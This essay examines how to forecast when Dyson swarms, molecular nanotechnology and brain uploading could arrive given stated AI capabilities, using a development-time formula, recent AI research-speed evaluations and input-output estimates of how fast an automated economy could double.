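# Forecasting Dyson spheres, nanotechnology and brain uploading from assumed AI capabilities

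## The forecasting problem and the three-step method

Known physics seems to permit Dyson spheres, molecular nanotechnology and brain uploading, but nobody can build them yet. A Dyson sphere is a huge array of solar collectors around a star. Molecular nanotechnology is manufacturing by machines that put molecules exactly where a design calls for them. Brain uploading means scanning a particular brain and running a model of it on a computer. Some forecasters expect such technologies within a few years after AI becomes able to do all research without human help.

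In *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, Denain and Ho (2026) quote Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at the AI evaluation group METR. She describes a vast population of superhuman AI agents that invents new technologies far faster than people could, including its own more powerful successors. She thinks that a "year or two into this process" the AIs will likely have "truly sci-fi technologies like near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology".

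Denain and Ho wrote their essay for the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, though the views are their own. They split the argument behind Cotra's forecast into two claims. The first is that once AIs do all AI research, they will improve quickly and far surpass human experts. The second is that enough of these AIs would then develop nanotechnology or a starship in only a couple of years. Denain and Ho find the first claim "quite plausible" because they see no bottleneck that is clearly strong enough to prevent it. They are much less sure of the second, which assumes that technology is held back mainly by a shortage of excellent workers. That may be true of only some technologies. For example, they note that a nuclear weapon is harder to develop than an axe, whoever does the work.

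### Why the second half has had less attention

People who study the first half have made it fairly exact. In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) reported on a workshop about the automation of AI research. In January 2026 Cotra published a numerical forecast in Planned Obsolescence, the newsletter she edits. She defined AI research as nearly fully automated if the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and its technical progress would slow by less than 25%. She gave a 10% chance that AI research would be this automated by the end of 2026. The threshold is debatable, and she questions it herself, but the forecast has a definition, a date and a probability.

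Denain and Ho rarely see anyone work out how hard a Dyson sphere or a molecular factory would be to build, given AI with specified capabilities. They know of one public example, Damon Binder's study of energy production after AGI. Binder designed a minimal solar power system that an economy with abundant robot labour could build, and found that it could double in size in a matter of weeks. The closest older literature is exploratory engineering, which uses only known physics to design technologies that nobody can yet build. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, for instance, combined a 1980s design for a self-replicating space probe with a procedure for taking planets apart, and argued that humanity could within decades launch a project to colonise the whole reachable universe. Such work usually doesn't specify who does the engineering or how fast they think. Denain and Ho want analysts to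 do the same kind of work, but to state which AI capabilities they assume and then vary them.

Denain and Ho doubt that economic growth figures can be used to predict when particular technologies will arrive. Economists' models of AI might suggest that if AGI made the economy grow ten times faster, a century of technological progress would fit into a decade. But gross domestic product (GDP) adds up the value of everything an economy produces, and a world economy a hundred times larger than today's might or might not contain an uploaded brain. The first working upload, in a laboratory, would barely register in GDP. Denain and Ho also point out that real GDP growth could fall during an automation boom that was explosive in every intuitive sense. This can happen because statisticians weight each sector by its share of spending, so goods that automation makes almost free lose their weight, and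 the sectors that still grow slowly come to dominate the total.

Estimates in "years of progress" have the same problem, because they don't establish whether a given technology would arrive within that much progress. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse discuss a century of technological progress in a few years. In *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan* (2026), Cotra tells Rob Wiblin that there is a good chance of something like 10,000 years of progress by 2050.

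An Effective Altruism Forum post, *the future will be weirder than that*, does take this further step. It argues that another 500 years of ordinary progress would at minimum yield molecular nanotechnology and self-replicating probes, so AI with a hundredfold speedup could deliver them in "five years or so". The post has the merit of making its assumption about AI explicit. But the 500 years is a guess about difficulty with no engineering behind it, and dividing by 100 works only if everything in those five centuries, including experiments and construction, speeds up a hundredfold. The post allows for "maybe more, maybe less", but the main question is how much more.

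### The three steps

Denain and Ho propose a procedure for questions of this kind:

1. Pick one technology and define it concretely. Their example is a self-replicating interstellar probe, which they define as a machine that lands in a new star system, builds copies of itself from local material and sends the copies onward at a large fraction of the speed of light.
2. State what the AI is like. One might assume AIs that can replace any employee who works remotely, each needing the computing power of a single H100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia. One might also fix how many AI workers there are, how fast they run and what robots or other machinery they control.
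3. Work out the time in which AI of that kind could produce the technology, or the resources that the work would use up.

The method produces a conditional forecast, so critics can identify which part they dispute. Someone who thinks the date is too early has to say whether the definition is too easy to meet, the assumed AI too strong, or the estimate of the work too low. Denain and Ho also expect negative results to be useful. If a billion AIs at the level of top human experts probably could not build molecular nanotechnology in a few years, anyone who still expects it that soon must be assuming that AI will have some ability beyond expert level, and can be asked to name it.

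They answer two objections in advance. The first is that the future is too uncertain for such exercises. They reply with cases where early engineering analysis proved correct, such as rockets and communications satellites, but admit that they picked these to make their point. The second is that nobody can model superintelligence. They reply that a result for weaker AI still gives an upper bound on the time needed, since smarter AI should be at least as fast.

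### What a capability assumption has to contain

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the cognitive work humans do, at a competitive cost. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best human experts at nearly all cognitive work. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calls a level between the two top-human-expert-dominating AI, meaning AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Denain and Ho's billion AIs are at this intermediate level.

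These terms are looser in ordinary use. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra compares two common definitions of AGI. OpenAI defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while Wikipedia defines it as matching or surpassing people at virtually all cognitive tasks. She tries to avoid the term because she finds it so vague. The difference matters a good deal for forecasts about physical technology, because "economically valuable work" can include welding and mining, which are not "cognitive tasks". Even a billion brilliant AIs that could do only cognitive tasks would need people or robots to build a solar collector they had designed.

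A usable capability assumption specifies how skilled the AI is, how many copies run, how fast they think, and what robots and laboratories they can use, so a label such as AGI is not enough by itself. In a later post for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra writes that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing its definition can easily double or triple the median forecast of the time until it arrives.

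### Three names, many targets

The names of the technologies are no more exact than the names for AI. Each name covers a range of targets, and reaching the easiest can be a different project from reaching the hardest.

When a Dyson sphere could be built depends mostly on how much of the star's light it must capture, so a forecast needs to specify that amount. A solid shell around a star would have to withstand enormous stresses and would drift off centre, so the workable form is a Dyson swarm, a very large number of separate collectors that orbit the star and capture much of its light. The solar-powered probes already orbiting the Sun are too few to count as one. Collectors covering about 70,000 square kilometres at the Earth's distance from the Sun, roughly the area of the Republic of Ireland, would at 20% efficiency match the 20 trillion watts or so that humanity now uses. Surrounding the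 Sun completely at that distance would take about four trillion times as much area, which means doubling the Ireland-sized array about 42 times.

The simplest forms of molecular nanotechnology, also known as atomically precise manufacturing, already exist in nature. Living cells contain ribosomes, molecular machines that join amino acids into proteins in the order a gene specifies. An engineer who designs new proteins and gets them to assemble into a small working device has used the cell's own tools to build a machine with molecular precision. The most advanced form would be a general-purpose molecular factory that takes in simple chemicals and makes large, strong products of almost any design, perhaps including another factory.

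In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra imagines superintelligent systems directing wet-lab research that leads to small, self-replicating, "semi-biological" machines. When the interviewer calls these nanobots, she answers that there is a range, from microbots to nanobots. Semi-biological replicators would start from cells, which already replicate, whereas a factory that builds in hard, dry materials would have no such starting point. Evidence that either technology is near is therefore weak evidence about the other.

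Brain uploading, technically called whole brain emulation, means scanning a particular brain and running a computer model of it. A modest target is a model that starts from a snapshot of the brain and reproduces its activity for a few seconds. The connections between neurons hardly change in that time, so the model can treat most of them as fixed. A lasting copy of a person has to keep learning, forming memories and reacting to the world for years while remaining recognisably that person. The model must therefore include the slow chemistry that strengthens and weakens connections, as well as a real or simulated body to supply its senses. Errors too small to matter over a few seconds could ruin the copy within a month. The choice of brain also matters, since whole brain emulation could mean modelling a worm's 302 neurons or a human's roughly 86 billion.

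### Development time and build-out time

Even with the target fixed, the time a technology will take has two parts. Development time runs from the start of a serious effort to the first working version, and build-out time runs from then until the technology reaches the intended scale. The balance between them varies by technology. A Dyson swarm could have a short development time, because the first collector might be an ordinary solar panel with a thruster, but a very long build-out. Uploading could be the reverse. The first human emulation might take decades of neuroscience, but it could then be copied like any other file, and build-out would be limited by the supply of computers. For molecular factories that can make more molecular factories, build-out time would depend on how fast they reproduce.

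Lee expects change to be slow mainly because building and deploying machines at scale takes time. His example is Starship, whose sidewalk delivery robots worked well when he visited six years earlier. He expected to see them everywhere soon, but they still aren't, although the company has grown a lot. He is not sure exactly why, but suspects a mixture of repair costs, thin margins and the human labour the robots still require. For humanoid robots, he expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with all the needed abilities to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable machines.

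Cotra replies by asking whether one should simply extrapolate if everyone agreed that the bodies were good enough and production doubled every year. She put current production at around 10,000 humanoid robots a year. Annual doubling from there reaches 100 million a year after a little over 13 years and a billion after nearly 17, which is inside Lee's range, so the two are closer than they sound. Lee accepts that costs fall predictably once manufacturing is scaling up, but he doubts that the robots are durable enough for the scaling to begin. Their dispute is largely about whether today's machines already count as the first working version. This calculation assumes annual doubling and doesn't address whether AI-run factories could double much faster.

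### Conditional forecasts and calendar dates

"Molecular nanotechnology within five years of AGI" is a conditional forecast, while "molecular nanotechnology by 2040" also requires a forecast of when AGI will arrive. Two people can agree on 2040 for opposite reasons if one expects AGI soon and slow engineering afterwards, and the other expects AGI late and fast engineering afterwards. They can also disagree about the date while sharing most of their views about AI.

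The disagreement between Cotra and Lee is close to this last case. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposed a milestone that depends on both halves of the argument: a population of AIs, with the mines, factories, power plants and robots that support it, that could keep growing if every human died. She thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, a median of fifty years and a 10 or 20% chance of never happening. Cotra recalls Lee writing that he would not be surprised if the necessary cognitive abilities existed within ten years, but that he thought there would not be enough physical bodies. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the raw capabilities exist. A large part of their disagreement is therefore about whether the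 milestone would follow the capabilities by a couple of years or by several decades, and most of it falls in the half of the argument that Denain and Ho call missing.

A conditional forecast needs a definite starting point. Cotra has proposed three thresholds for any sector of the economy. At "adequacy", machines can just barely keep the sector going without people. At "parity", removing the AIs would slow the sector more than removing the humans. At "supremacy", the sector would do better without humans. She applies each threshold to AI research and to AI production, which covers the chips, factories and power plants that AI runs on. By the time AI reaches supremacy in production, she argues, humans would be worse than useless at practically any goal in the physical world, from mining ore to terraforming a planet. If nanotechnology is forecast to arrive two years after supremacy in AI research,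 much of the robotics and factory building has to happen within those two years, whereas that work would already be complete if the two years began at supremacy in AI production.

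## How a fixed level of AI becomes a development time

Suppose that a forecaster has defined the technology and chosen a level of AI, and that the AI gets no better while the work is under way. A simple formula then gives a rough development time:

T = S + W/E

T is the development time in years. W is the research work that the technology needs, measured in expert-years, so a task that would occupy ten human specialists for three years counts as 30. E is the number of effective experts, meaning how many human specialists it would take to do the work as fast as the AI does. S is the minimum physical time, which covers sequential steps that more or smarter workers cannot shorten, such as tissue growth or a spacecraft's flight.

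If a technology has W = 20,000 expert-years and S = 2 years, a thousand experts would need 20 years for the research, so T is 22 years. A million experts would finish the research in about a week, but T would still be about 2.02 years. Making the workforce a thousand times larger therefore makes the project only about 11 times faster.

This changes which errors matter. With a thousand experts, a tenfold underestimate of W means the project takes 202 years instead of 22. With a million experts, the same mistake adds about two months, while a tenfold underestimate of S adds 18 years. A forecast that assumes abundant AI therefore depends much more on a good estimate of S than on a good estimate of W.

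The formula also assumes that a million experts work a thousand times as fast as a thousand. Real groups lose efficiency as they grow, because members duplicate each other's work and wait for each other's results. If speed rises only with the square root of headcount, a thousandfold increase in staff makes the research about 32 times faster. The research then takes a little over seven months instead of a week, and T is about 2.6 years.

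| Experts | T in years, if speed rises in proportion to headcount | T in years, if speed rises with the square root of headcount |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 22 | 22 |
| 10,000 | 4.0 | 8.3 |
| 100,000 | 2.2 | 4.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.02 | 2.6 |

Adding S to W/E assumes that nobody does research during the waits. If research and waiting overlapped completely, T would equal the larger of S and W/E, so the sum would overestimate T by at most a factor of two. That error is tolerable because estimates of W and S for technologies that don't exist could easily be off by more.

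### What goes into E

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes an unusually detailed assumption about AI capabilities in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. His "powerful AI" is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work alone on tasks that take days or weeks. Millions of copies run at once, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The AI has no body, but it can control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. His later essay *The Adolescence of Technology* repeats the definition unchanged.

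A million copies running at ten times human speed could, in theory, do the work of 10 million experts, which is about the number of human researchers now working in the world according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. At that rate, 20,000 expert-years of work would take less than a day.

But copies and speed are not interchangeable. Suppose again that a thousand human experts would need 20 years for the research. A thousand AIs that think 100 times faster would need 0.2 years, because each does one expert's job faster. A hundred thousand AIs at human speed have the same total capacity, but under the square-root rule they would take two years. An assumption that gives only the total capacity therefore doesn't determine the development time.

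The assumption also has to include computing power. If each AI worker needs one H100 chip, as in one of the cases Epoch AI suggests, a million workers need a million chips, not counting any used for simulations. Research that relies on simulated experiments would have to divide the available chips between running the AI workers and running the simulations.

Amodei's definition is less specific about physical work. It allows the AI to direct experiments but doesn't specify how many laboratories and robots the AI has. It also leaves open what the AI is permitted to do, for example whether it may order dangerous chemicals or test an implant in a person. Two forecasters using this definition could reach very different dates if one assumes ten automated laboratories and the other assumes ten thousand.

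### How much does more intelligence help?

Economists use "marginal returns" for the extra output from one more unit of an input when the other inputs stay the same. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. Amodei wants people to ask about the "marginal returns to intelligence" too, meaning how much being smarter helps with a given task and how soon. He lists several things that limit intelligence or have to accompany it, including the speed of the outside world, data that may be missing, systems too chaotic to predict, constraints imposed by people and laws, and the absolute limits set by physics. Missing data can be a harder limit than slow experiments. He points out that particle physicists already have many theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. Extra experts could not finish that part of W until someone built a bigger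 accelerator.

For biology, Amodei guesses that powerful AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He reasons that a very small number of discoveries, perhaps one major one a year, drive more than half of the field's progress. Most are new ways to measure living things or intervene in them. He thinks that with many more talented researchers, such discoveries could come at least ten times as fast, because the same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck, and because some came much later than they could have. Biologists knew about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could serve as a general gene editor.

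The CRISPR example is weaker evidence than it seems because it was chosen in hindsight. Bacteria have many odd features, and a researcher in 1990 looking for the useful one would have had to investigate many others. Amodei's numbers are best read as guesses, which is how he presents them.

He is "very skeptical" that 100 years of biology could fit into one year, but open to the idea that 1,000 years could fit into 5 to 10. T = S + W/E would give both results if most discoveries are independent of each other. Each experiment takes time, and researchers must run some minimum number in sequence, so even modest progress takes years. Ten times as many independent projects can run side by side in those years, adding to W but hardly to S.

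A technology that depends on one long chain of steps gets no such benefit. Brain uploading may be such a technology, and single laboratory steps in it can last months. Amodei thinks uploading is almost certainly possible in principle, but that technical and social obstacles will likely keep it outside his 5-to-10-year window, even with powerful AI.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue for a similar rate, a century of progress in a decade, across technology as a whole. They use a standard growth model with two kinds of diminishing returns. Each advance takes more effort than the last because researchers have already found the easier ideas, and researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. They calculate that research effort would have to grow at least 600-fold over ten years to produce a century of progress. In their conservative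 scenario, AI training runs stop getting larger, but research effort still grows 10 million-fold in the decade after AI matches the total research effort of humans. The formula here doesn't include growth in E, but their replies to physical obstacles are directly relevant to S.

They accept that extra thinking would be less useful because research also needs experiments, equipment and physical labour, so they raise the required growth in research effort from about 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. This is reasonable where thought can substitute for experiment. AIs could reanalyse old data, simulate what people now test, or spend the equivalent of millions of researcher-years planning the most informative experiments. But the adjustment doesn't account for delays that extra effort can't shorten, such as a step that takes two years however well anyone plans it.

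Their other main reply is that the slowest fields don't determine the average rate of progress. Even if medicine and high-energy physics did not advance, mathematics, computer science and computational biology might still supply a century's worth of progress. This may well be right about the average, but it doesn't help to forecast a single technology. Rapid progress in mathematics would bring uploading little closer if the slow step were in the anatomy laboratory.

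Some critics doubt that skill far above the human level would add much. The economics blog Noahpinion quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who compares raising intelligence to "making the ball rounder", where each improvement matters less as the ball approaches a perfect sphere. But the limit may be far off. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that human researchers differ only modestly in brain size and years of education, yet in some fields the exceptional ones are hundreds of times more productive than their peers. Even if Chollet is right, more copies and faster thinking would still raise E, but forecasters would have less reason to expect a superintelligence to find a route to nanotechnology that needs far less work or far fewer experiments.

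### Experiments, hands and permission

The most serious objection to short development times is that some experiments can't start until earlier ones finish. According to Amodei, growing cells or waiting for a reaction can take days or weeks, animal experiments take months, and experiments on people often take years. Eight rounds of three-month animal experiments, each designed from the results of the one before, take two years however many AIs analyse the data.

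AIs might shorten this by needing fewer rounds or by inventing a quicker kind of round, such as a test on cells that replaces a test on animals. Amodei expects AIs to get around many of their limits in this way, given time. An S taken from present laboratory practice is therefore probably too high, since it includes experiments that a better researcher would have skipped. But a forecaster who wants a lower figure should be able to name the quicker method that justifies it.

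Another objection is that much laboratory and factory skill is tacit. People learn it by doing the work and seldom write it down, so an AI that has learned mostly from text may not have it. The AI could learn by directing people and watching what happens, but only as fast as those people can work. Suppose that 1,000 of the 20,000 expert-years in the example are skilled bench work, and that only 200 technicians or capable robots are available. The bench work would then take five years. Even if a million AIs did the other 95% of the work almost instantly, T would be about seven years instead of two.

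MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that people managed by AI could run the extra experiments at first, with robots taking over later. In early 2025 they compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of "an extremely drunk person", but noted that it was improving rapidly. The tacit-knowledge objection is therefore much weaker if the assumed AI capabilities include millions of dexterous robots.

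Regulation causes delays that aren't physically necessary. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, much faster than usual, and Amodei thinks about two months would arguably have been enough. He also thinks trials are slow partly because many drugs barely work, so only a large trial can show whether they help. Approval goes faster when the effect is large, so an AI that designed much better drugs would shorten their trials. This doesn't apply to harms that take years to appear, which could be the main worry with a brain implant or a self-replicating machine. A forecast should state legal delays separately from S, because a government could remove only the legal delays.

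### What current AI systems show about the three quantities

The evaluation group METR measures AI skill by "time horizon". It gives models tasks that people have also done, and finds how long a task takes a skilled person when a model has a 50% chance of completing it. On METR's original chart, this length doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the chart in November with far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

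A time horizon indicates which pieces of W an AI can do without help. It does not give a value for E, because it measures the longest task a model can finish rather than how many tasks it finishes in a year. It also contains almost no information about S, because the software tasks used to measure it rarely involve waiting for anything physical.

The doubling time of AI time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the figures to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that multiplying task length by the same factor does not always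 add the same difficulty. Across 228 tasks and 26 AIs, 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Actual research is also messier than METR's tasks, as METR acknowledges in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. METR's November update included some tasks that call for judgement. In one of them, according to Newsroom America, METR staff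 judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

Because of these gaps, a million copies of a present-day model cannot do the work of a million experts on a whole project. If AIs could do 95% of W in the example and a thousand people had to do the rest, the human share alone would take a year.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a small trial, compares the effect of two models on E more directly. Researchers randomly assigned participants to Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6 and gave each person eight hours of active working time to speed up a program for training an AI model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. The trial was a pilot with a single task and an easily measured goal, and it doesn't measure the speedup over working without AI.

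In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports METR's estimate for an entire research organisation, which is that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI doing AI research. Outsiders can't check this well because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Doubling the overall pace of progress is a large effect, but far from the hundredfold speed-up that some nanotechnology forecasts rely on.

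### Fewer experiments for the same result

AI research also involves waiting, because a researcher often needs the result of one training run before choosing the next. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models use limited experiment time on eight open-ended AI research problems. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI, the same in every run, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt had 40 hours on a single H100, running one experiment at a time. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two per problem, and the best human attempt on each problem was the standard for comparison.

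The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it typically needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. It cost about $280 per attempt, compared with about $9,100 for an expert.

The computing was sequential, so this result is relevant to a project's waiting time as well as to E. Good researchers had spent hours on experiments they could have avoided by choosing better. If the same ratio held for animal experiments, which nobody has shown, the two years of sequential tests in the earlier example would shrink to about ten months. Jaffe and Sherburn note that extra hardware is no substitute for a longer run. A longer run allows more rounds of learning, while a larger cluster only allows more experiments per round.

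Part of the gain may come from predicting the results of experiments, because an AI that can do this doesn't need to run them. In a separate test, Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments. The models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of a naive guess, which repeats the previous score, and the best accuracy that random variation allows.

The problems suited AI in some ways. Scoring was accurate and usually took under ten minutes. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the two models they tried became about half as efficient, though four problems are too few to establish the drop statistically. Models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from noise. None of the 540 AI submissions they classified contained a truly new component, but neither did any of the human ones, so 40 hours on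 one chip may be too little for invention.

TasteVal gives AIs the research problem, and they seem to be worse at choosing problems themselves. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, while another human researcher would agree on an estimated 77%. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models design better political science studies than a leading scholar's published ones, but mostly fail to pick better questions. Someone who wants a molecular factory has chosen the goal, but the AIs would still have to choose hundreds of smaller problems to solve on the way. Poor choices would raise W, because the AIs would spend expert-years on approaches that fail.

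### Designs that still need a laboratory

For molecular nanotechnology, the most relevant current result is in protein design. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) describes general-purpose models that design proteins by reasoning and writing code, a job that usually requires specialised biology software. A Japanese news summary, oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計* (2026), gives the laboratory results. OpenAI's partner Onava made and tested 322 small proteins, each meant to bind to one of five targets, and 35 (10.9%) did. Of those 35, 18 bound to one target and only one bound to another. Specialised software had helped to choose which candidates to test.

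This is evidence that AI can take over a skilled part of W, the design of a molecule for a stated purpose. Onava had to make all 322 designs to find the 35 that worked, because the models' predictions could not identify them in advance. For one protein, that failure rate need not add much time, because a laboratory can test hundreds of candidates side by side. It adds more when a machine needs several new parts. If each of three parts had the same 10.9% chance of working, independently of the others, only about one complete design in 780 would work. Engineers would test the parts separately and then combine the good ones, which adds another round to S. Before a protein that binds its target can be used, it must also be tested for binding to anything else, stability, the intended biological effect and safety. These tests lengthen S wherever one has to wait for another.

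## Industrial data on how fast automated factories could multiply

The formula T = S + W/E covers the time until a technology first works. After that, no fixed set of factories could finish a project on the scale of a Dyson swarm in a reasonable time. The factories would have to build more factories, so the build-out would take roughly the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings.

Growing a millionfold takes about 20 doublings, which is 20 years if the stock doubles every year but only nine months if it doubles every two weeks. The size of the goal matters far less than the doubling time, because a goal ten times as large adds just 3.3 doublings. If the stock doubles every year, a forecaster who underestimates the goal tenfold would predict 20 years instead of 23, while one who underestimates the doubling time tenfold would predict two years instead of 20.

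Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, has tried to calculate the doubling time from data on present-day industry. In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), the first part of a series, he assumes that AI and robots can do all human work but that technology otherwise stays as it is, so that his estimate doesn't depend on further inventions.

The assumption about robots needs some defence, since definitions of AGI usually cover only cognitive work. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate machinery. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and surgeons now use them too, so a machine with a competent controller can do skilled physical work. This argument is a good answer to doubts about dexterity, but a weaker one to Lee's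 doubt about whether humanoid robots are durable enough to be worth making by the million.

### How a table of purchases gives a growth rate

Binder starts from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The entry for aluminium smelting, for example, includes ore, electricity and machining. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s and used it in 1945 to project American steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. The US government surveys businesses every five years, and its most recent full tables describe 2017. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment that each industry owns.

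The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how fast an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes. In a simple example, an economy's only product is a machine that makes machines. A stock of 100 machines produces 120 a year. Production uses up 50 of those, and 10 more replace machines that wear out, which leaves 60 to add to the stock. The stock grows at a rate of 0.6 a year and doubles in about 14 months.

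With hundreds of industries the same balance becomes

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x is the list of every industry's yearly output. The table A gives the goods each industry uses up per dollar of output, D gives the replacements for worn-out equipment, and B gives the equipment and buildings that must already exist to produce that output. The von Neumann growth rate is the largest g for which the two sides balance, and the doubling time is 0.69 divided by g. At this maximum every industry grows at the same rate, because otherwise some would run short of supplies.

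An economy growing that fast would produce a very different mix of goods and services from today's. In Binder's solution, construction rises from 4.7% of US output to 19.5%, and machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%. Most services and consumer goods nearly vanish, because making more factories doesn't require them.

### The result for 2017 production methods

Binder adds the complications one at a time, so each row of the table includes the assumptions of the rows above it. The doubling times are in months, converted from his growth rates.

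| Assumption added | Plants keep today's hours | Plants run day and night, with normal downtime | Plants never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Industry must build the robots and chips | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Mining and fossil fuels need twice the capital | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| New equipment and buildings take time to install | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| People consume part of the output | 36 | 26 | 15 |

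He thinks an automated economy would operate somewhere between the last two columns, so it would double in 9 to 14 months if it reinvested everything. He bases his headline figure of about a year on this range.

Robots and chips make little difference because they would be cheap next to wages. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces labour at $30 an hour earns back its price in six weeks. At Binder's central estimate of the computing needed to do a human brain's work, a server costing $425,000, including its share of the data centre, replaces more than a hundred workers. The plausible range for that estimate spans four orders of magnitude. Binder writes in his article that even tenfold higher costs would not affect growth significantly, but by his own figures they would raise the doubling time from 11 months to 18, with plants running day and night and before any construction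 delays. The conclusion that output could double in a year or two still holds, but cheap computing matters more than he suggests.

Construction delays slow growth because a half-built factory produces nothing. In an economy that doubles every ten months, materials tied up for two years could have been used to more than double output. Binder's main case assumes an average wait of six months for structures and one month for equipment. Six months corresponds to a factory that takes a year to build, since builders install materials throughout construction and the average wait is about half the total time. Most factories now take one to two years, though Tesla's Shanghai plant took 168 days. With plants running day and night and no extra mining or fuel costs, raising the average wait for structures from six months to two years would lengthen the doubling time from about 13 months to 17.

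Scarce metals are a minor obstacle, since mining them is a small part of the economy. Energy is a bigger one, because building enough capital to quadruple the economy would use up most remaining oil, and burning coal on the necessary scale would be disastrous for the climate. With plants running day and night and no construction delays, the economy would double in 11 months on fossil fuels, about 17 on nuclear power alone, and about 18 on solar panels and batteries alone at projected 2030 costs. The third row of the table therefore understates how much a complete switch to solar power would slow growth, and Binder's article gives a doubling time closer to two years than one for an electrified economy. Even that may be optimistic, because his solar case includes only four hours of storage, which he accepts is not enough.

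### The years before fast growth begins

These figures describe an economy that already has the right mix of industries. The United States has plenty of shops and offices but too few machine-tool factories, so Binder calculated how quickly it could shift to that mix if AGI arrived now. He kept consumption at its present level and directed investment to the industries that most restricted growth.

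Machinery and metal production could double within months, because they start from a low base. Electricity would take about four years to double and another two to double again, because it is already a large industry and new power stations need a lot of capital. Five years after full automation, the power supply would be only two to four times its present size. A forecaster who assumed a one-year doubling time from the start would expect it to be 32 times as large.

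On the other hand, 2017 methods are a poor guide to the methods a robot economy would use. Companies bought expensive machinery to save on wages, which makes less sense once labour is cheap. A steel mill from 1947 employed far more people than a modern one but used less capital per tonne of steel, so robots could expand a 1947-style industry faster. When Binder let each industry combine old and new methods, removed offices and other facilities that exist only for human workers, and allowed for cheaper, less durable equipment, his central estimate of the doubling time fell to between four and eight months. This estimate still assumes no new technology, a simplification he treats as temporary.

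### A solar grid designed to copy itself

Binder's study of energy production, the fourth part of his series, drops the restriction to existing methods and allows for decades of engineering progress, but it excludes molecular nanotechnology. He chose energy because, of the industries he compared, power generation takes the longest to produce as much output as its own construction uses. In an electrified version of today's economy, solar power stations would take about 1.6 years to generate the electricity needed to build the same capacity again. The corresponding time for machine tools and steel is less than a month.

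The central quantity is the energy payback time, the time a power source needs to produce the energy used to build it. If a panel takes 100 megajoules to make from raw materials and delivers 10 megajoules a day, its payback time is ten days. An economy that runs on such panels cannot double in less than about seven days (0.69 times ten), even if it puts all its energy into making new panels and nothing else limits its growth.

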